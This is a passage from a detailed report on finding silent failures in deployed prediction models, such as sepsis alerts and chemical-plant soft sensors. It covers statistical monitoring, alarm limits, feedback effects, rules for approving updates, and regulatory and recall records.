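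D3M detected the loss of accuracy on microscope slides from an unfamiliar hospital 93% of the time with 20 slides and 99% with 50. It did much worse on heart disease records from other hospitals, succeeding 25% of the time with 20 patients and 69% with 50, with standard deviations of around 30 percentage points between repeated runs. Detectron, an older method, did better on the heart records, at 57% and 82%, but it needs the original training data, which a supplier may not be able to share.

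Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records with a model that predicts death within 14 days. The model, trained on data from before 2018, barely changed in accuracy in the following years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that mixed in older patients, accuracy fell and D3M detected the failure. They warn that small samples give noisy results, which could lead to alert fatigue among the people who monitor the model.

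Even a perfect method of this kind would miss a failure in which the inputs still looked normal. If a new strain of bacteria doubled the risk for patients with the same vital signs and laboratory values, the versions of the model would disagree no more often than before.

### Checking against a second measurement

Plants have a great advantage in finding silent failures because they can check a soft sensor against a laboratory sample within hours. Feedback may keep the soft sensor's reading on target while the product goes out of specification, but the laboratory test can still show the problem.

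Suppose the difference between the estimate and the laboratory result varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and the sensor develops a bias of 0.4 points. The average of n differences has a standard error of 0.3/√n, so the bias equals three standard errors when

n = (3 × 0.3 / 0.4)² ≈ 5.

At two samples per eight-hour shift, this takes less than a day. However, the laboratory's instrument can also drift, and a technician who records the wrong sampling time will compare the result with the wrong estimate.

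Hospitals can compare a sepsis model with a simple bedside score and investigate when the two start to disagree more often. The comparison doesn't show which is wrong, and both may miss the same patients. Reviewing records is more conclusive but slow, because at Michigan's rate of about one missed case per 50 unflagged encounters, reviewers would have to read about 2,000 records to find 40 missed cases.

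### How long confirmed outcomes take

Suppose a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 45%, and the hospital confirms 40 cases a month. With n cases, the standard error of the measured sensitivity is √(0.6 × 0.4/n). The drop of 15 percentage points equals three standard errors when

n = 0.24 / 0.05² = 96.

The hospital therefore waits 2.4 months, plus the time it takes to confirm the diagnoses. Even then, it has only about a 50% chance of noticing the drop in sensitivity, because the measured sensitivity is about as likely to be above 45% as below it. To have a 90% chance, the hospital would need nearly 200 cases, which would take about five months to collect. Meanwhile, the model misses six more patients a month than before.

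A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart can be faster because it updates after every confirmed case instead of waiting for a batch. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study from 2026, cites earlier work that used such charts to monitor clinical AI. For missed cases, the chart follows

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + mₜ − k),

where mₜ is 1 if the model missed case t and 0 if it flagged it. The hospital investigates when S reaches a limit h. A good choice for k is halfway between the acceptable miss rate and the one the hospital wants to detect, here (0.40 + 0.55)/2 = 0.475.

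Each missed case then raises S by 0.525, and each flagged case lowers it by 0.475. S tends to fall by 0.075 per case at a miss rate of 40% and to rise by the same amount at 55%. Because S cannot go below zero, a long good period does not hide a later decline. With h set to 7, the chart would detect the drop after about 77 cases on average, or 1.9 months.

### When an alert changes the outcome

Even complete outcome data can mislead, because an alert may lead to treatment that prevents the event it predicted. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of septic shock and another 900 a 5% risk. Without treatment, 40 patients in the first group and 45 in the second would go into shock. The model flags the first group, and treatment prevents half of that group's cases, so the observed rate is 20% and the correct 40% prediction looks too high.

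| | Without treatment | With treatment of flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Shock among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Shock among the other 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Measured PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Measured sensitivity | 47% | 31% |

The model is as good as before and has helped prevent 20 cases of shock, but a CUSUM chart of its sensitivity would raise an alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a "victim of its own success". Van Calster and colleagues also note that using a model in practice can invalidate its predictions.

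Retraining on these data could harm patients. The new model would learn that patients like these 100 have a 20% risk. If the alert threshold is 30%, such patients would no longer trigger an alert, doctors would no longer treat them early, and there would be 20 more cases per 100 patients.

A model can also look accurate because of the harm it does. If doctors withhold treatment from patients it predicts will die, more of those patients will die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can do harm while performing as well as it did before deployment, and that a decline in how well it ranks patients by risk can be a sign that it is helping them.

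Analysts can partly correct for the effect of treatment on a model's measured accuracy. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) uses the example of TREWS, a sepsis system that estimates the risk of septic shock if a patient receives only standard care. When a patient gets extra treatment after an alert, nobody observes what would have happened under standard care, so uncorrected measures of accuracy are biased. One remedy is to judge the model on untreated patients, giving more weight to those who resemble the treated ones. Suppose the model flags 100 patients and predicts a 40% risk of shock for them. If 20 go untreated and eight of those develop shock, the estimated risk matches the prediction. But doctors may have left those 20 untreated because they looked well, and the estimate would then be too low. The method also fails if doctors treat every flagged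 patient, because there are no untreated patients to compare them with.

Withholding some alerts at random would give a cleaner comparison, but this is hard to justify for sepsis. It may be easier to justify where the action is less urgent. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) considers one such case, a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, where the clinician chooses whether to schedule a follow-up appointment after five days.

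A soft sensor avoids this problem because it estimates the product's current purity, and later adjustments can't change whether that estimate was right. A plant model that predicts bearing failures does have the problem, since a bearing that technicians replace early never fails in service. The technicians can take the old bearing apart and look for wear, but doctors have no comparable way to confirm that a treated patient would otherwise have gone into shock.

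### Telling a fault from a new product

Plants often change products or settings on purpose, and an anomaly detector can flag these changes as faults. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, using simulated data from a mill that rolls steel into thinner sheets. The simulator used measurements from a real plant. The first 8,000 of 10,000 records came from one common product. The next four blocks of 500 records covered a new product, a bearing failure during the rolling of that product, and then two more new products in turn. Four standard anomaly detectors trained on the common product tended to flag the new products as well as the failure.

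The researchers first use a Page-Hinkley detector, which accumulates deviations much as a CUSUM chart does, to find when a change occurred. It detected all four changes, 10 to 50 records late, and took longest to detect the failure.

After each change, the method takes a model that detects defective bearings, adapts it to the new data, and calculates how much each signal contributes to its predictions. The contributions of motor current and torque at the damaged stand shifted clearly during the failure but were more stable for the new products. An engineer compares these shifts with the raw signals and the repair history to decide whether the mill has a fault. An attempt to automate this last step also raised alarms for torque at two undamaged stands.

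The test included only one failure, and every change was sudden. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues say that gradual changes remain among the hardest to locate, and wear and fouling are usually gradual. They also warn that automatic adaptation may treat a fault as a new product and teach the model that the fault is normal. A production schedule would help distinguish planned changes from faults, because an alarm when nobody has changed the product is more likely to indicate a fault.

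### Setting alarm limits

A lower limit finds failures sooner but causes more false alarms, and staff who investigate too many of these may stop investigating alarms. The table gives approximate results for the CUSUM chart above, with 40 confirmed cases a month. The last column assumes that sensitivity falls from 60% to 45% about once every two years.

| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average cases needed to detect the drop | Extra missed cases before the alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
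|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 year | 51 | 8 | 34% |
| 7 | 4 years | 77 | 12 | 67% |
| 9 | 14 years | 104 | 16 | 87% |

Raising the limit from 5 to 7 removes about three quarters of the false alarms, but the model misses about four more cases before each real alarm. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work an investigation takes and whether staff would still take the alarms seriously if two in three were false. The limit of three standard errors in the batch calculation is stricter than most hospitals need. With separate batches of 96 cases, it would raise a false alarm less than once a century.

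Limits also have to allow for the number of tests. A hospital that tests 50 inputs every day with a p-value limit of 0.05 should expect 2.5 false alarms a day. Dividing the limit by 50 cuts this to about one every 20 days. An alarm then requires a p-value below 0.001, which 999 shuffles can't produce, so the hospital needs more shuffles.

A better signal can reduce false alarms without delaying real ones. Mascha (2023), in *VMLC*, describes a camera system that inspects laser welds at a factory of the lighting company Osram. A second network reconstructs each image, with larger errors on images unlike those in its training data. The system averages the reconstruction error over 50 images and signals that a repair is needed when the average is more than three standard deviations above normal.

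Mascha tested this by gradually shifting and rotating the images to imitate a loose camera, and assumed that each repair fully corrected the camera. The accuracy figures give equal weight to good and defective welds.

| When the camera was repaired | Repairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 63.5% |
| At fixed intervals | 4 | 84.9% |
| When the reconstruction error was high | 4 | 96.2% |
| When the classifier's confidence was low | 14 | 96.2% |

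Relying on the classifier's confidence led to ten more repairs with no gain in accuracy. Each repair can stop the production line, and Mascha warns that operators who are called out for no apparent reason soon lose trust in the system.

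## Updating, withdrawing and reporting on a model

After a monitor raises an alarm, staff have to decide what to do with the model, often before they know the cause or whether the model is failing. They have five main options.

| Response | When it suits | Usual time needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | The problem seems confined to one ward, product or operating range | Minutes to hours | The problem is wider than it looks |
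| Switch off | The fallback would do better than the model | Minutes | Staff lose the correct outputs too |
| Roll back | The problem began with an update | Minutes to hours, if the old version is ready | The old version no longer suits the site |
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks cases well but its risks are wrong | Days to weeks | The correction hides a faulty input |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcome has changed | Weeks to months | The new version has faults of its own |

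A site can roll back to an earlier version of a model only if it has kept everything that version needs, including its alert threshold and the code that prepares its inputs. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for governing clinical software, logs every change, stores a way to reverse it, and runs each update in shadow mode before giving it more authority. A rollback can't help if the patients or the feedstock have changed, because the old version would run under the same new conditions.

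In a hospital, switching off a weakened model can do more harm than leaving it on. In the earlier sepsis example, the model was still better than none after its sensitivity fell to 40%, and switching it off would have meant about one fewer timely treatment every three days. In a plant, a conventional controller can usually take over from a learned one, though it uses somewhat more energy, so engineers can switch off a learned controller when they only suspect it is failing.

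### Who decides, and how fast

How quickly a failing model should be withdrawn depends on how quickly it can cause harm. The weakened sepsis model misses about one extra case a day, so the decision shouldn't wait for a committee that meets monthly. In the earlier reactor example, the temperature can rise by 4 °C a minute, so an operator or an automatic switch has to be able to act without waiting for approval.

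Health Data Management says a hospital should decide, before it introduces a device, who can override it immediately, who can suspend it across a unit, and who can bring it back into use. The clinician at the bedside can override it. To suspend it, the hospital needs someone on call at night and at weekends. The decision to bring it back can wait for evidence, and people other than the model's developers should make it. Drills can then test whether these arrangements work. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, recommend a governance committee that understands both the system and its clinical use.

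### Michigan's sepsis alerts in 2020

The University of Michigan paused alerts from the original Epic sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported that there were too many alerts. According to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the university's clinical AI committee made the decision, and the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

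*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) checked the nurses' reports against the records of four health systems, including Michigan's. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The fall in patients alone would have raised the share to 14%.

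The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show that the model had become worse. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even correct alerts can be a burden when staff are short, and many sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals but varied more among smaller ones, so switching the model off everywhere would have been hard to justify.

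Michigan could act within weeks because the problem caused too many alerts and a committee already had the authority to respond. If the pandemic had instead made the model miss more cases, nurses would have received fewer alerts and had little reason to complain.

### How an update can do harm

An update can teach a model to treat a fault as normal. Suppose a plant corrects its soft sensor after each laboratory sample by

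c_new = c + 0.3 · (laboratory result − estimate),

where c is a correction already included in the estimate. The laboratory's analyser then develops a fault and reads purity 0.4 percentage points too high. After five samples c has grown to 0.33, and the controller has let the true purity fall from 99.0% to 98.67%. Meanwhile the gap between the laboratory result and the estimate, which would have revealed the fault, has shrunk from 0.4 points to 0.07. Engineers can cap the total correction and raise an alarm when it reaches the cap. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues, who warned of the same danger in a steel mill, acknowledge that experts can't investigate every suspected change by hand.

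Retraining can also improve a model's average performance while making it worse for one group. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sepsis cases, 200 of them in cancer patients, and the old version flags 60% of cases in patients with and without cancer. The new version flags 68% of cases in patients without cancer but only 45% in those with it. Overall sensitivity rises because the new version finds 634 cases instead of 600, but it misses 30 more cancer patients. The decline could easily go undetected if the test set included only 40 cancer patients with sepsis.

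Models can also interfere with each other. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation based on intensive care records, in which using models to predict kidney injury and death could impair the later performance of those models and others. A hospital that retrains one model therefore needs to know which others have influenced the care recorded in its new training data.

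### AEGIS: rules for approving an update

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, October 2026) sets out explicit rules for deciding whether to release an update. Each time developers retrain a model, it assesses separately whether they can release the new version and whether the version already in use is still safe.

The method keeps a fixed "golden" test set that developers never use for training. Each new batch of data serves first to test for change and then joins the training data. In a demonstration on sepsis, the researchers applied these rules in order:

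- reject the new version if its sensitivity is below 0.65;
- send it for clinical review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first version;
- approve it conditionally, with closer monitoring, if the inputs have drifted moderately;
- approve it if it passes every check.

A separate alarm goes off if the version in use does badly on new data or if the inputs have changed drastically. If a new version is rejected while this alarm is on, the site has no version it can trust and needs its fallback.

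The sepsis test used public intensive care records from two hospitals and a golden set of 4,067 patients. The researchers altered the data for several of the later versions to produce particular decisions.

| Version | New circumstances | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First model | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0.922 | Approve |
| 1 to 5 | More records from hospital A | 0.742–0.753 | 0.926–0.932 | 0.922–0.924 | Approve |
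| 6 | Records from hospital B | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.922 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Clean batch, but hospital B's records remain in the training data | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.922 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.956 | 0.920 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean batch | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.919 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted values and labels | 0.428 | 0.999 | 0.912 | Reject, with alarm |

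Retraining can invalidate a threshold, as happened with version 10. Its AUROC was only 0.010 below that of the first version, so it still ranked patients almost as well, but it found 43% of sepsis cases instead of 72%. Version 9 would have about doubled the number of false alerts on a ward, because it flagged 14.4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 6.7% for the first version. It was approved because its specificity was still above the 0.60 required by the rules.

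The approval of version 8 is harder to explain. The rules sent version 7 for review but approved version 8, whose sensitivity was even further below the first version's. The researchers say a simpler form of the rules would have sent version 8 for review too. They argue that an alarm about the old version strengthens the case for releasing the new one. But problems with the old version don't make the new one's lower sensitivity less important.

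The researchers also tested whether the drift measure could tell the two hospitals' batches apart when the data were unaltered. With 25 patients per batch its AUROC was 0.82, and with 100 or more it separated the hospitals perfectly. At the threshold chosen in advance, however, it flagged none of hospital B's 100-patient batches, 11% of its 200-patient batches and all of its 500-patient batches. It raised no false alarms in 100 batches from hospital A. The published scores appear to be the share of 34 inputs whose distributions had changed. If so, about a third of the inputs would have to change to reach the threshold, and a new analyser for a single laboratory test would not trigger an alarm.

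The second demonstration used brain scans from 2,601 patients. The model outlined tumours, and the researchers scored the overlap with experts' outlines from 0 to 1. Of 12 retrained versions, five passed the approval rules and seven failed. The score on the golden set, a fixed test set, fell from 0.742 for version 7 to 0.698 for version 12, while the score on new batches rose from 0.892 for version 7 to 0.931 for version 11. Versions 8 to 12 all failed because they scored lower than version 7 on the golden set. Whether they should have failed depends on which patients the model would be used for next. A fixed test set helps catch versions that have become worse on earlier kinds of patient, but it can also block a version that works better on current ones.

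In the study, allowing each version to score slightly more than 0.019 below the last release would have turned all five rejections into approvals. Each approved version would have become the new standard, so several small declines would have added up to 0.044. A site should therefore compare a new version with a fixed standard as well as with the last release.

Afdideh and colleagues present AEGIS as a proof of concept and call its thresholds illustrative. The sepsis model used data from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, so it did not predict sepsis in advance. The drift measure cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

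### Change control in medicine and process safety

Medical and process safety regulators handle model updates differently. The FDA lets a manufacturer agree future changes with it in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), the plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Some changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

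In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) process safety standard requires management of change at plants with large enough quantities of dangerous chemicals. Before changing technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must document the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train affected workers before the changed process starts up. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which meets the same design specification.

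| | FDA plan, if the sepsis model is a device | Management of change, for a soft sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | The manufacturer | The employer that runs the plant |
| Approval | By the FDA, once, for a defined set of changes | By the plant, before each change |
| Before retraining | Confirm that the plan covers local retraining | Record why the sensor needs it and which controllers and alarms use the estimate |
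| Before use | Pass the tests in the plan and update the instructions | Assess the effect of a wrong estimate, update procedures and train operators |
| If the change goes further than planned | Usually a new application | A new review |

A plan for updating a sepsis model might allow a hospital to refit it on its own patients using the same inputs. The plan could require the refitted model to have a new threshold, at least 60% sensitivity on unseen cases, and no large loss of performance in any patient group. It would not cover extending the model to children.

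A retrained soft sensor is hard to justify as a replacement in kind if its estimate moves a valve. It reads the same instruments and estimates the same quantity, but the new function can give a different answer to the same readings. OSHA's guidance on the standard lists revisions to computer programs among the changes to equipment. A plant could not hold a review each time a soft sensor corrects itself after a laboratory sample, but it could review the correction formula and its limits once, much as the FDA reviews a plan.

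Hospitals could review new equipment as plants do. A plant must review a new feedstock or instrument before introducing it, and the review can include the models that depend on it. At Texas City, such a review could have caught the level transmitter whose data sheet described the wrong fluid. An FDA plan covers only changes to the product, so it doesn't require a hospital to check its sepsis model when the laboratory buys a new analyser.

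### Legal duties in late 2026

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, US law treats clinical decision support software as a medical device unless it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information such as patient records, support a professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendation. The last condition is hard to meet for a model made of hundreds of decision trees.

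The FDA said in 2022 guidance that software is a medical device if it raises an alert for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, and in 2024 it authorised one sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore. But hospitals had used Epic's model since 2017 without FDA review, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. A hospital therefore needs to ask its supplier whether a product is authorised, and for what use.

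Device manufacturers must report serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that draft guidance from 2025 also says manufacturers should have a plan to monitor performance after sale. Hospitals have narrower duties. If a device may have contributed to a death, they must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer by the same deadline, and can choose whether to report malfunctions.

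The EU's Medical Devices Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor devices after sale. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists the duties that the AI Act adds for high-risk systems: risk management, data governance, documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most medical AI that needs an outside body's approval under device law counts as high-risk.

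These duties do not yet apply, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists directly, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Critical infrastructure here covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A soft sensor that estimates purity in a chemical plant would usually fall outside this category.

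Once the duties apply, a hospital or utility that deploys a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, ensure that the input data it controls suit the system's purpose, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. A deployer that substantially modifies the system takes on the supplier's duties, and this could include a hospital that retrains a model. Afdideh and colleagues say that "substantial modification" is still ambiguous, and that the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's plan.

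### What recalls show

Recalls are the most accessible record of problems with medical AI, but they don't measure how often models fail. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events. Others had causes, such as physical hazards, that may have been unrelated to a learned model.

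About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as roughly double the figure for all devices cleared in the same way. This compares the timing of recalls, not their frequency, and 96.6% of the AI devices had no recall in their first year. Many of the devices were also too new to have had later recalls, which inflates the share of recalls that came early.

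Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall after adjustment for other factors. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a less certain link. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices studied. The recall figure was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjustment, devices with missing information about such studies had 1.39 times the recall rate, but the range for that estimate, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, which would mean no difference.

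Ren's study also found that 12.1% of devices that combine software with equipment had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software. Stand-alone software may be safer, or users may notice a broken machine more easily than a score that has become less accurate.

### The TruDi reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker added machine learning in 2021. In 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in roughly the three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports alleged that the system had given surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

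The reports do not establish that AI caused the injuries, because they are unconfirmed, may be incomplete, and come from an FDA system that is not designed to determine causes. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence of a connection. The number of operations is also missing. If surgeons used the system ten times as often after 2021, the number of reports could have risen about as much without any change in risk.

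The company says its machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and plans a path between two points, so errors in locating an instrument could come from another part of the system. To test the link, investigators would need the software version and position records for each operation, and a comparison with similar operations done without the AI functions. Still, an increase this large is good reason to investigate.

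### Why silent failures rarely reach a register

Incident registers record individual events, so they can miss a silent failure that is visible only across many cases. Even a working sepsis model misses many cases, so a single missed patient doesn't show that the model has malfunctioned. In the earlier example, a drop in sensitivity from 60% to 40% led to about four extra deaths in six months among 1,000 sepsis patients. If 15% of such patients normally die, the hospital expects 150 deaths, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 11. Nobody would notice the extra four, and a doctor who reviewed one of those deaths would find a patient with a severe infection who was treated late.

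Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis of 943 adverse events in the FDA's database, which concluded that the database can't capture distribution shift because a shift is not an adverse event. Staff are often unsure whether an error has occurred. In a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, ECRI (2026) found that 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% didn't know whether they had. Nine per cent reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and specialised to give a national rate.

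Registers may not show which products use AI. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, describes a 2026 study of 1,546 software entries in the EU's device database. The researchers found 386 products with AI functions but could identify only 28 of them from the database alone.

Reporting rules for industrial plants have a similar gap. US companies must report a release that kills or seriously injures someone to the Chemical Safety Board within eight hours. OSHA's standard also requires them to investigate near misses that could have led to a catastrophic release, but companies normally keep the investigation reports internal. Neither rule applies if a soft sensor's error only spoils a batch of product.

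### ECRI's monitoring project

In the work it announced in November 2026, ECRI plans to collect performance data as well as incident reports. According to a December release (ECRI, 2026), it will recruit hospitals across the United States under its FDA contract, analyse 12 months of data from the AI devices they use, and publish the results on public dashboards. It will also test some devices in its own laboratory. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so if the 12 months begin after that, a full year's results can't appear before spring 2028.

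Comparing many hospitals could reveal a decline in a model's performance that no single hospital has enough cases to detect. It could also show whether a problem comes from the product or from one site. But hospitals that volunteer may monitor their models more carefully than the rest, and the contract covers medical devices, so a sepsis score without FDA authorisation might be left out. The dashboards will also need a common definition of each outcome, including sepsis.
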